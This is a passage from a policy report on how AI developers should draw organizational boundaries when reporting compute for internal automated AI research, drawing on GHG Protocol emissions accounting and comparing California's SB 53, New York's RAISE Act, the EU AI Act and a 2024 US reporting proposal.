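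The Anthropic figure can be checked roughly against its sales. If each dollar of sales needed the same amount of compute, hosted inference would have used about 89 percent as much compute as Anthropic's direct sales. If hosted inference also added 25 percent to Anthropic's own compute, Anthropic would have used about 28 percent of that compute to serve direct customers. That would leave most of it for research, training and other uses, which is plausible for a company developing new models. The calculation would fail if cloud customers bought a very different mix of services from direct customers.

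Operational control, one of Epoch AI's two considerations, should decide who reports the compute. Revenue, the other, is a poor test because the companies can change who receives it without changing how the machines are used. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share (Microsoft, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that the payments had been for OpenAI products that Microsoft resold on its cloud. Under a revenue test, the machines serving those customers would have stopped counting as OpenAI's compute when the payments ended, even if they kept handling the same requests. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue, up to a cap, but this does not give Microsoft the right to choose OpenAI's experiments.

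Hosted inference therefore belongs on the line for outside compute. The partner decides how many machines run the model, and its customers decide what to ask. The developer cannot use those machines for an experiment instead, so it lacks research control. This is true even though the developer supplies the model, and supplying the program was the test for rented machines. If the developer rents chips from the partner and runs the service itself, it can reassign the chips, and they count as borrowed compute.

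The choice of boundary has less effect on the amount of compute reported for internal automated research, because answering a partner's customers is not internal research on any definition. But it can still distort a percentage. If OpenAI used 340,000 of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for automated research, that would be 20 percent of its rented compute, but only 16 percent of a total that included hosted inference at Epoch AI's central estimate, and 13 percent at the upper bound. A developer could therefore make its research look smaller by including hosted inference in the total. A reporting rule should define the total as owned plus borrowed compute and list hosted inference separately.

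The one exception is when a developer's own researchers call their model through a partner's cloud service, perhaps because the developer's machines are full. The partner still runs the machines, but the work is the developer's research, so the developer should report this use under outside compute and estimate the chip-hours from the tokens it bought.

### An investor that does research with the developer's model

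The hardest case is when an investor uses a developer's unreleased model for the investor's own AI research. Suppose an investor owns 25 percent of a developer and receives an early copy of its new model. For 30 days, the investor's staff use the model to design and run experiments on 5,000 H100s that the investor owns. The experiments use 3.6 million chip-hours.

The case is invented, but existing licenses could make a similar one possible. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and it now also trains its own models. According to HotHardware, it unveiled seven in 2026, including MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft says it trained without refining it from OpenAI's or anyone else's models. This is not evidence that Microsoft uses unreleased OpenAI models for research.

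| Rule | Investor | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial control | 3.6 million chip-hours | 0 |
| Research control | 3.6 million chip-hours | 0 |
| Outside compute, shown separately | 0 | 3.6 million chip-hours |

Financial control and research control give the same result here only because the investor owns the chips. If it rented them on ordinary terms, the current emissions rules for financial control would exclude the chips from the investor's boundary, and both companies would report zero. Research control would still assign all 3.6 million chip-hours to the investor, because its staff choose the experiments. The investor's 25 percent stake does not affect any of these results.

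The developer can use the outside compute line to show that others are doing research with its model, but any industry total must exclude that figure.

Even with the right boundary, both companies could leave the work out of their reports. If asked about internal automated research, the developer could truthfully say that the work took place inside another company, and the investor could truthfully say that the AI system was not its own. A reporting rule should therefore cover AI research that any AI system carries out for the reporting company, including a system that the company licenses or borrows.

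The investor would have to supply the compute figure because it has the job records, while the developer may know little more than the date it handed over the model. If the investor instead sends requests to the model on the developer's machines, the developer can count the tokens but cannot see how many chips the investor's experiments used.

A developer could use its license to require a partner to share the figures, as DHL did with its transport firms. That is harder when the partner also competes with the developer. Microsoft, for example, would have good reason not to tell OpenAI how much compute it uses for each line of research. The developer could instead name the investor to the regulator, and the investor could then report in confidence. Neither company would need to see the other's report.

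If the developer's researchers choose the experiments, the chip-hours are the developer's borrowed compute, even if the investor charges nothing for the machines. If staff from both companies work together, the classification depends on who can decide what runs next. A contract that gives the developer the results does not establish that the developer had this control, because a company can receive findings from research it had no power to direct.

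### Funds that do not consolidate the companies they control

The investors described so far hold minority stakes. A fund that bought a majority stake in a developer would raise a different problem, because accounting rules may excuse the fund from consolidating a company it controls.

Under international accounting rules, such a fund is an investment entity. It raises money from investors, provides them investment management services and commits to investing solely for returns. It records most of the companies it controls at fair value, roughly the price it could sell them for, instead of consolidating them. This suits its investors, who want to know what the holdings are worth. The fund still consolidates subsidiaries that provide services related to its investment activities.

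The exception matters for emissions because the GHG Protocol's draft defines financial control by consolidation. A fund that owned 80 percent of a developer could decide who ran it and still report the developer's emissions under investments in scope 3, rather than in its own scopes 1 and 2.

The result can also depend on the accounting rules of the fund's parent. Under international rules, a parent that is not itself an investment entity consolidates everything it controls, including the companies its fund controls, so their emissions enter the parent's scopes 1 and 2. Under US rules, the parent keeps the fund's treatment, and the same emissions go to scope 3. Two parents with identical holdings could therefore report very different scope 1 and 2 totals.

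GHG Protocol's working group considered whether the draft definition of financial control was good enough for investment entities. At the July 2026 meeting, 26 of 38 members supported keeping it, none opposed it and 12 abstained. GHG Protocol later added survey answers, which brought the result to 36 of 47 in support, one opposed and ten abstaining. The lack of opposition in July is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because nearly a third of members abstained and one explained that the topic was new to them.

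One remaining concern is that emissions would move into a less scrutinized category. GHG Protocol replied that the emissions would not disappear, because the revised standard would make scope 3 reporting compulsory, including investments, but it acknowledged that they might be less prominent there. Another member pointed out that many private equity firms do not qualify as investment entities and may have to reclassify emissions as their ownership and control of companies change.

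Some investors would prefer to go further and keep all portfolio emissions together, whether or not they control the companies. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 2, Meeting #14* (2026) record a June discussion in which a member with experience of investment groups said the industry tends to do this. Stakes change often, and a fund's figures would be hard to follow if a company moved between scopes each time. That concern is fair, but putting every company under investments would keep the figures steady by leaving even fully controlled companies out of the fund's main total.

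For compute, a regulator can avoid most of this by requiring the company that runs the research to report. A developer would then report the same chip-hours whether a fund or its founders owned it. The fund's accounts would matter only if the rule relied on owners to report for the companies they hold.

A financing vehicle can also own the chips. Augment Pulse describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which a company set up to buy Google's chips leases them to Anthropic. The deal is reportedly meant to stay off the balance sheet. If an investment entity controlled that company but did not consolidate it, a rule based on the entity's accounts could leave the chips out of its main figures. Under research control, Anthropic would report the chips as borrowed compute for as long as it chose which jobs ran on them.

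## Subsidiaries, parent companies and joint ventures

A developer that owns other companies has to decide how much of their compute to report as its own. This is easy for an ordinary subsidiary. In an example from Deloitte's *Control Approach*, Company A owns all of B, B owns 90 percent of C, and C owns 80 percent of D. Suppose B, C and D each do 1 million chip-hours of automated research in a quarter.

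| Subsidiary | A's economic interest | Equity share | Either control approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| C | 90% | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| D | 72% | 720,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | | 2,620,000 | 3,000,000 |

Under both control approaches, A counts all of D's work because it controls D through the companies in between.

The 380,000 chip-hours that equity share leaves out correspond to outside shareholders' stakes in C and D. If those shareholders are pension funds, nobody reports this part of the research, even though it ran on machines that A's group controlled.

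### Minority interests

Outside shareholders' stakes in a subsidiary are called minority interests. If GHG Protocol's draft rule on disclosing them applied to compute, A would report 3 million chip-hours and separately show that 380,000 of them are attributable to outside shareholders. For D alone, the figure is 280,000, of which 200,000 are attributable to D's own outside shareholders and 80,000 to C's.

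This split would help an investor work out its economic share of the research, which is harder without the equity share approach. But A should not subtract the minority shareholders' part from its total, because a developer could then lower its figure by selling shares. For example, selling 49 percent of a subsidiary that does 10 million chip-hours of research would remove 4.9 million from the parent's report, even though the research stayed the same.

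The split is only a recommendation, so many companies may skip it. In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 2, Meeting #9* (2025), one working group member warned that companies often take the easiest route, and another added that readers of a standard often treat "should" and "may" the same.

### One approach for the whole group

The present rules require a group to use the same approach for every subsidiary (Exponential Roadmap Initiative, *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements*, 2026). According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 2, Meeting #12* (2026), 10 of 18 working group members preferred the current rule, 5 wanted to give subsidiaries more freedom and 3 abstained. Thirteen of 18 also opposed an exemption for companies whose national law requires a different approach.

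The strict rule may require a subsidiary to prepare one set of figures for its national regulator and another for its parent. Members who do this kind of double reporting told GHG Protocol in July 2026 that moving emissions between scope 3 and scopes 1 and 2 is complicated.

For compute, using one approach across a corporate group is worth the burden, because mixed approaches can omit a whole cluster. Suppose a subsidiary owns 75 percent of a data center company that an outside partner runs. If the subsidiary reports under operational control, it leaves out the company's cluster. If the parent uses financial control but calculates its total by adding up its subsidiaries' reports, its total omits the cluster too, even though the parent consolidates the company that owns it.

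### Developers inside larger groups

Counting all the compute in a corporate group works well for a company that does little except AI, but less well for Google, which rents chips to cloud customers and uses others to run its search and advertising products. Google's total compute is far larger than what its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses.

Epoch AI estimated the compute of three such groups at the end of 2025 and made rough guesses at how much of it went to their frontier AI work, including serving the resulting models to users.

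| Group | Compute | Part used for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million H100-equivalents owned, perhaps 4 million running | Probably slightly under half |
| Meta | About 2.3 million owned, fewer running | About half in mid-2025, possibly more since |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 600,000 to 700,000 used | Most of it |

The lower figure for Google is based on an assumed lag of one quarter between the sale of a chip and its first use. Epoch AI gives no percentage for xAI, so "most of it" is an inference from the company's business.

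The guess for DeepMind starts from Google's statement that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's. And some of the other half runs recommendation systems and similar products, which it does not. If $G$ is Google's total, $g$ is the compute that serves Gemini inside the cloud business and $r$ is the internal compute used for other things, DeepMind's compute is

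$$D = \frac{G}{2} - r + g$$

DeepMind therefore uses more than half of the total only if $g$ is larger than $r$. Epoch AI guesses that $r$ is larger, but Google publishes neither number.

Small errors in this guess can change whether DeepMind appears to have more compute than OpenAI. With 4 million H100-equivalents running, a 40 percent share would give DeepMind 1.6 million and a 55 percent share would give it 2.2 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, and Epoch AI says it is unclear which of the two had more.

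The estimate for Meta is weaker still, because the even split between frontier AI and recommendation systems comes from third parties and predates Meta's decision in late 2025 to put much more money into its new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI thinks the laboratory probably had less compute than OpenAI.

xAI's two Colossus data centers had about 550,000 H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, more than half of them in Colossus 1, which Anthropic now rents. SpaceX is expanding Colossus 2, with a target of about 1.4 million.

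### Reporting by group, legal entity or research unit

A regulator could ask for figures from the parent company, each legal entity or the research unit. Reports from the parent are the easiest to check for completeness, but a regulator would learn very little about AI research from a single total of 4 million H100-equivalents for Google.

Requiring each legal entity to report separately would be worse. One subsidiary may employ the researchers, another may own the chips and a third may sign the cloud contracts. If the law required only the first to report compute on its own machines, that subsidiary could truthfully report zero, as Developer B did under the ownership rule.

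The research unit's own figure is closest to what outsiders want, but the company decides where the unit ends. A company could lower its AI laboratory's figure by moving a team of automated researchers to its advertising division. Epoch AI notes that frontier AI work can overlap with work on recommendation systems, so the boundary is often unclear even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

The parent should therefore report chip-hours for the whole group, with separate figures for research, serving the group's AI models and everything else. Research control determines what goes into the total. The total excludes chips that Google rents to outside customers, because the customers choose the jobs. It includes chips that run Google's recommendation systems, because the parent could reassign them to research, even though DeepMind can't do so by itself. Automated AI research would count wherever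 in the group it took place.

This approach uses research control both to identify the company that has to report and to sort the machines. GHG Protocol's working group has had trouble with a similar distinction. In a September 2025 poll of 15 members, 7 thought operational control applied best to assets or operations, 7 thought it applied equally to whole companies, and 1 thought it applied best to companies. Compute reporting needs both levels, so the law should place the duty to report on the parent company but apply the test to blocks of chips.

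A group-wide report would take more work than a figure for the laboratory alone, and Google or Meta could fairly object that a regulator has no interest in how many chips they use to recommend videos. The group could report those chips as a single number. Without that number, nobody could check whether the group had moved research onto those chips.

### Joint ventures

Accountants distinguish three levels of power over a shared business. A company with sole control can make the important decisions alone. Companies have joint control if they must all consent to those decisions. A company with significant influence takes part in the decisions but can't make or block them by itself. Accountants usually presume that a company has significant influence if it holds at least 20 percent of the votes.

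Suppose two developers each own half of a venture with 20,000 H100s and have joint control. The chips run automated research 24 hours a day for 30 days, which comes to 14.4 million chip-hours.

The current emissions rules make an exception for partners with joint financial control, who each count their equity share of the emissions. By analogy, each developer would report 7.2 million chip-hours, and the two reports together would cover all the work.

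The draft revision removes this exception. Partners usually don't consolidate a venture they control jointly, so each would report its share of the venture's emissions under category 15 of scope 3 (investments). The same rule applied to compute would leave 7.2 million chip-hours outside each partner's main total.

| Rule | First partner's main total | Second partner's main total |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |
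| Current financial control | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |
| Draft financial control | 0 | 0 |
| Operational control, first partner runs the venture | 14.4 million | 0 |
| Operational control, venture runs itself | 0 | 0 |

The zeros under the draft may not apply to every kind of shared arrangement. Under international accounting rules, partners with direct rights to a venture's assets and direct obligations for its debts record their shares of both in their own accounts. Under the draft, those shares might then stay in the partners' main figures. GHG Protocol plans to add examples for such joint operations.

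Moving a joint venture's emissions to category 15 does limited damage if scope 3 reporting becomes compulsory, because the company would still generally have to report them. However, they could fall within the 5 percent of scope 3 emissions that the draft lets a company leave out. The damage could be greater for compute, because two developers could put their most advanced research in a joint venture and both report less research in their main totals than before.

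### Who consolidates a special-purpose company

Some ventures exist only to own a building or a stock of chips. These special-purpose companies often have little money from shareholders and leave them few decisions, because contracts settle most matters in advance. Counting shareholder votes therefore doesn't show who controls such a company.

US accounting rules use two conditions instead. A company must consolidate a special-purpose company of this kind if it both can direct the activities that most affect the special-purpose company's economic results and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains from it. International rules use a similar combination of power and exposure to results.

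These tests serve investors and don't always match the ordinary meaning of control. For this reason, one working group member suggested renaming the financial control approach the "financial statements approach."

Three AI ventures show how the tests work. The terms below are those the companies or the press reported when the ventures became public in 2025. Ownership and accounting may have changed since, so a regulator would need each partner's latest accounts.

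In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with Blue Owl, an investment firm, for Hyperion, a data center campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. Funds that Blue Owl manages would own 80 percent of the venture and Meta 20 percent. The venture would own the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment. Meta would manage construction and the property, and would rent the campus on four-year leases that could be extended. It would also guarantee the site's value to the venture, up to a cap, if it left during the first 16 years.

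The funds own most of the venture, so they receive most of its profits. But the guarantee could cost Meta a lot if Meta left and the site was then worth little. Meta's financial exposure is therefore probably significant, which satisfies one of the two conditions.

The result then depends on whether Meta has power over the decisions that most affect the venture's results. If those decisions are mainly about finding the next tenant or selling the site, and the funds make them, Meta lacks the necessary power. If they are mainly about construction and daily management, the case that Meta has power is much stronger. Meta reportedly concluded that it did not and left the venture out of its consolidated accounts. That reading is defensible, but it requires a judgment about which decisions matter most for a building designed around one tenant's needs.

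The Blue Owl funds may not consolidate the venture either, if they qualify as investment companies and record it at fair value. Under GHG Protocol's draft definition of financial control, the venture's emissions would then fall in category 15 for both owners. Meta would still report the emissions from its own use of the campus in scopes 1 and 2 under all three options the working group is considering for leased assets, because a four-year lease normally goes on the tenant's balance sheet.

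None of this affects the compute figure much. The assets Meta announced for the venture don't include chips. If Meta owns the chips it installs there, it reports them as owned compute in a rented building, regardless of which company consolidates the venture.

Press reports in October 2025 described a differently structured vehicle for xAI, in which a company connected with the investment firm Valor would raise money to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for about five years. The main risk is how much the used chips will be worth when the lease ends. If the investors bear that risk and decide what to do with the chips afterward, xAI would probably not consolidate the vehicle. The draft's category 15 would not cover it either if xAI owns no shares. Under research control, xAI reports the chips as borrowed compute while it chooses the jobs they run. If xAI rents some of them to Anthropic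 as part of the Colossus 2 deal, Anthropic reports those.

When OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate in January 2025, they gave SoftBank financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. If a company that owned a Stargate site divided its decisions this way, SoftBank might count the site under financial control and OpenAI might count it under operational control. If SoftBank used operational control and OpenAI used financial control, neither would count it. However, "financial responsibility" is not an accounting term, and SoftBank would count the site under financial control only if it consolidated the company that owns it. Stargate sites have different owners, so each needs its own test. For compute, OpenAI would report any machines on which it chooses the jobs, whoever owns the site.

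### A venture that nobody reports

In all three of these ventures, a developer uses the machines and can report them. The gap appears when a venture has its own researchers. Suppose, in the earlier example of two developers sharing 20,000 H100s, that the venture's own staff decide which experiments run. Neither partner consolidates the venture or has operational control of it, so all 14.4 million chip-hours are missing from both partners' main totals.

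GHG Protocol's staff told the working group in March 2026 that the parties to a shared arrangement need to use the same approach to avoid double counting or omitting emissions. That advice is sound for a venture with one clear operator, but it doesn't help here. If both partners used the draft's financial control approach, or both used operational control, the reported total would be zero.

The separate figure the draft recommends wouldn't fill the gap either, because neither partner has operational control of this venture. Under the draft's rule about the party with the greatest power, that party might be the venture itself.

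Research control also assigns the compute to the venture, since the venture's staff choose which jobs to run. That assignment is right if the venture files a report. But a law may cover only companies above a certain revenue, and a research venture that sells nothing could fall below any such threshold.

Under one possible backup rule, the venture reports its own chip-hours if either partner has to report, whatever the venture's size. If it can't or doesn't, the partners choose one of them to report 100 percent. If they fail to do that, each partner reports 100 percent on a separate line under the venture's name, and the regulator counts the work once in the industry total. One working group member described it as best practice for the contract to name the company with operational control. The backup rule would make this the easiest course, because agreeing on who reports is less trouble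 than reporting the same work twice.

The main objection is that a partner could have to report research it doesn't direct. A half-owner may be able to block the venture's budget but have no say over its experiments. The partner may also lack the venture's job records, which the venture may have good reasons to keep from both developers if they compete elsewhere.

This departs from the principle that companies report what they control. It seems justified as a last resort, provided the venture's compute is reported on a separate line so that readers don't mistake the venture's research for the partner's own. A partner with joint control can also refuse to approve the venture's budget until the agreement gives it the totals it needs. It doesn't need a description of the experiments. In July 2026, a working group member similarly suggested that leases could require landlords to share energy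 data in physical units.

The rule still needs a provision for ventures without joint control. If three developers each own a third and any two can outvote the other, no fixed group of partners has to agree, so accountants would not call it joint control. Each partner could say it had only significant influence. In such ventures, the AI developer with the largest share should have the duty to report. In a tie like this one, all three should report the full figure until they agree on which one will do so.

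## How AI laws and proposals already assign compute

AI laws in California, New York and the European Union use compute mainly to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. They count the operations used to train a model, so most questions about who owns the machines don't arise. None of these laws produces a figure for the compute a developer uses in research. A US rule proposed in 2024 would also have covered companies that hold large computing clusters.

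| Rule | Who must report | Whose machines count | Internal research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Any that the developer used to train the model | Not counted, but large developers summarize risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, including joint ventures | The same | The same |
| EU AI Act | The provider that puts a model on the market | Any that contributed to the model's training | Counted only if it contributed to a particular model |
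| Proposed US rule, 2024 | Those who train large models or hold large clusters | Any used for the training run, or the cluster itself | Not counted, but cluster capacity sets an upper limit |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes both the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning. A developer counts the computing power it "has used, or intends to use" to train the model, so rented chips count as much as owned ones. Developer B, which rents all of its chips, therefore can't report zero.

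The law leaves out most of the compute that automated research needs. Neither running the AI systems that do the research nor training the small trial models in their experiments adds to a frontier model's training total. An H100 has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations per second. If B's 10,000 chips reach 40 percent of that, they do about $10^{25}$ operations in 30 days. At that rate, B's experiments would take nearly ten months to do as many operations as the threshold, and the law still wouldn't apply if that work was spread over thousands of small models.

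SB 53 also leaves a gap when two companies train one model together. Suppose each contributes $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The total is $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, so the result is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and on a literal reading neither company qualifies. A court might treat the two as one developer, but nothing in the law's definitions requires this.

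SB 53 draws something like an organizational boundary for revenue, but not for compute. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The law doesn't define control. As under the two control approaches in emissions accounting, an affiliate's revenue counts in full or not at all.

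Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's summary, says affiliates may include major investors. An investor that controls the developer would count, but a large minority stake such as Microsoft's in OpenAI probably isn't enough. The answer doesn't matter for OpenAI or Anthropic, because each has far more than $500 million in revenue of its own.

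Only large frontier developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A laboratory that sells nothing could raise billions of dollars, train a frontier model and use it only for research without having to send these summaries, unless a company with enough revenue controlled the laboratory.

Even large developers don't have to include compute figures in these summaries. The public will not see the summaries, because California receives them in confidence and exempts them from its public records law. A California Legislature analysis lists an amendment that removed the risk assessments for internal models from public disclosure.

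The law only partly covers an investor's research with a developer's unreleased model. Giving another company a frontier model to use counts as deploying it, so the developer would have to publish a transparency report, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model itself. But the duty to summarize internal risks covers a large developer's use of "its frontier models", so the investor would not have to provide a summary for research with a model that somebody else trained.

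California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer each year, starting by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. It could use the first review to recommend closing the gap for shared training.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) uses California's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and affiliate almost word for word, and requires the same summaries of risks from internal use as California.

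Unlike SB 53, it defines "person" to include joint ventures and groups of persons acting in concert. Two companies that each supplied $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to a shared model could therefore count as one frontier developer. The revenue test could still exclude a research venture owned by two equal partners. If neither partner can control the venture alone, each could argue that it isn't an affiliate, and a venture with no sales would then fall below $500 million however much its owners earn.

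The act also requires large developers to disclose their owners. A privately held developer must list every owner with an interest of at least 5 percent, but a publicly traded one lists only those with at least 50 percent. Amazon, a minority owner of Anthropic, would probably be on the list while Anthropic is private and would drop off once its shares trade publicly. The list would help a regulator find connected companies, but developers don't have to give exact percentages, so nobody could use it to calculate an equity share of compute.

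An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will receive these filings. The disclosure statement must contain all the information the office requires, which arguably lets the office ask for compute figures without a new law. A developer could reply that the provision is about who owns and runs the company.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to an organizational total. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That test added up spending across frontier models but left out spending on other research, and the amendment replaced it with the revenue test.

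Spending is also an awkward measure when companies get compute in different ways. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, and another may pay with an investor's cloud credits. The California State Assembly's analysis of *SB 1047*, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, describes a cost threshold that avoids this problem by using the average market price of cloud compute when training began. At an assumed market price of $2 per chip-hour, Developers A and B would each report $14.4 million for their 7.2 million chip-hours, even though only B rents. Any rule under which developers report spending on research compute should use the same method.

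### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns its duties for a general-purpose model to the model's provider. The provider is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that pays another to build a model and then markets it under its own name is therefore the provider. A cloud company doesn't become the provider of a customer's model by renting out the machines.

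The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also cover shared projects. If a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case. A default like this is useful for compute because it makes one party responsible for reporting before anyone has settled who controlled which machines.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the company would have to use more than $10^{25}$ to become the provider. The rule separates the two companies' work by how the model was trained, regardless of either company's accounts.

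The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. The total covers activities intended to improve the model before release, such as pre-training (the main training run), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. It therefore includes the compute a developer's AI system uses to write training data for the next model, which is one kind of automated research. The case for counting an experiment that only shows researchers which training method works is weaker, because none of its output goes into the model.

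It is less clear whether the Act covers purely internal use. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) argue that several provisions of the Act and its Code of Practice apply to internal use, though the Act isn't explicit about this. Developers that sign the code must assess a model's ability to automate AI research and describe how they have used the model, including in developing other models. The EU's AI Office could learn from this that a model does research, but not necessarily how many chip-hours the research took.

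### The US rule proposed in 2024

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from anyone who carried out a training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations, or planned to within six months. The requirement would also cover anyone who acquired, developed or came into possession of a computing cluster with fast internal links and a peak speed above $10^{20}$ operations per second, about that of 100,000 H100s.

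The second test would have been hard to apply to rented clusters. xAI built Colossus 1, so it would clearly have had to report the cluster. Anthropic is renting the whole site, and whether it has come into possession of the cluster depends on whether possession means physical custody of the machines or the exclusive right to use them. If either counts, both companies would report the same 300,000 H100-equivalents.

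IAPS's comment on the rule, *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, focused on who else could take part in reporting and proposed a voluntary route for individual employees and third parties. This could help when a cluster's owner and tenant each have a reason to leave reporting it to the other.

The rule never took effect. It was meant to implement an executive order that President Biden issued and President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. It is still the closest the US government has come to collecting figures for both the stock of compute and its use in training, though it would not have collected figures for how much of a cluster's time went to research.

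Cloud companies' records could fill part of that gap. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies estimate the total compute each customer uses on a cluster. That total is an upper limit on the compute used by any single job, even if the company doesn't know what the customer was doing. The limit helps a regulator looking for one large training run. For research made up of many small jobs, the total is more useful as a measure of all the jobs together than as a limit on any one of them.

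If a developer rents compute from several suppliers, each supplier's estimate covers only part of the developer's total. CSET compares this with a company that keeps accounts at several banks. The company can still combine them in one set of books because accounting standards specify how. Without such a standard for compute, Anthropic's suppliers could each send a regulator correct figures that can't be combined into a meaningful total.

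### Proposals for reporting internal use

Researchers have proposed reports that come closer to measuring automated research, but the two main proposals don't define an organizational boundary. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that developers report how much of their internal inference (running trained models) goes to internally deployed models. Under their proposal, a model counts as internally deployed if it does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems used to build models, even if it is also available to the public.

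That definition suits automated research, since a released model can run experiments just as well as an unreleased one. But Charnock and colleagues also describe the measure as a comparison between internally deployed and public models, which can give the opposite result. If a developer's staff do all their research with its public model, almost all internal inference counts as going to an internally deployed model under the definition, but none does under the comparison.

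Developers could also choose between reporting in operations, chip-hours or tokens. Suppose an internal model handles 20 percent of a developer's tokens and uses ten times as much compute per token as the other models. It then accounts for 71 percent of the operations. A regulator would have to pick one unit before comparing companies, and operations or chip-hours would be better than tokens because token counts don't reflect the size of the model.

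Two of Delaney and colleagues' indicators measure research resources. One resembles Toner and colleagues' comparison of human-designed and AI-designed experiments, but also accounts for who coded them. Delaney and colleagues don't specify how to classify experiments that an AI system designed and a person coded, which may be common. The other indicator compares spending on inference for AI research with researchers' salaries.

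Both sets of measures are expressed as comparisons, but they still depend on a boundary. If a developer ran all its human-designed experiments on chips it owned and all its AI-designed experiments on rented chips, an ownership rule would put the AI share at zero, while a rule based on control of the research would count both kinds of experiments.

The two proposals also differ on which models to include. Delaney and colleagues focus on systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released, and let a report on the riskiest model cover similar ones. This keeps a safety report manageable, but a compute report with the same rules would omit a lot, because it would exclude research done by fully released models and might also omit research done by the second-riskiest model.

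Casper and colleagues come closest to defining an organizational boundary. Under their principles for compute accounting, a developer can span several legal entities, and its total includes compute that it buys or obtains through partnerships. A developer therefore couldn't shrink its total by training a model in a subsidiary. But the principles are for calculating an AI model's cost and compute, and it's unclear whether basic research that isn't tied to a model counts. They also don't include a test, such as financial or operational control, for dividing everything a group of companies does.

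### Attaching compute to a model or to an organization

For regulating models, the legal approach has advantages over the emissions approach. It counts the compute from every machine that contributed to a model, so selling chips and leasing them back doesn't change the total. If a joint venture uses 14.4 million chip-hours to train one model, all of them count toward that model's total, even if no partner consolidates the venture. The total also gives some indication of the model's abilities, which stay the same if the developer sells the model or a thief copies it. Regulators can learn much less about any particular model from a company's annual compute.

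Counting compute by model still requires a boundary, because somebody has to file the report. That is why these laws define providers, persons and affiliates. SB 53 has a gap for shared training because it counts the model's compute as a whole but applies only if a single person used enough of it.

The approach works poorly for continuous research. Suppose a developer spends 90 million chip-hours on automated research in a year and releases three models. Many of the experiments will have helped all three, some will help only later models, and others will have failed. Dividing the chip-hours equally assigns 30 million to each model, but that split is arbitrary. Assigning each model all the research it may have benefited from could bring the combined total to 270 million. If the developer released nothing that year, it would have no model to assign the research to.

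Emissions accounting has also had difficulty assigning research to individual products. GHG Protocol's separate standard for product emissions doesn't require companies to include research and development, because that work doesn't directly make any one product. Those emissions belong in the company's corporate inventory instead. Compute used for research should go in the organization's total for the same reason.

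Reports tied to a model's release can also come after its developer has begun using it. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to Delaney and colleagues, and the company announced the model on April 7. A report due at the announcement would have come six weeks after internal use began. Charnock and colleagues warn that reports tied to releases may miss ongoing research, and recommend reporting at least every 90 days.

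A more promising version of model-based counting would assign research compute to the model that does the research, rather than the one that benefits from it. Every chip-hour used by Mythos Preview and the experiments it launched would count toward Mythos Preview, including chip-hours at a partner company. This would avoid having to divide the compute among future models. It would also count research that an investor does with a developer's unreleased model.

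Internal models pose a difficulty because, as Delaney and colleagues note, they often evolve through short-lived variants and experimental changes. Several models may also work on one experiment, with one proposing it, another writing the code and a third checking the results. Counting the experiment once for each model would triple its reported compute, while counting only the model that launched it would leave out the others' work.

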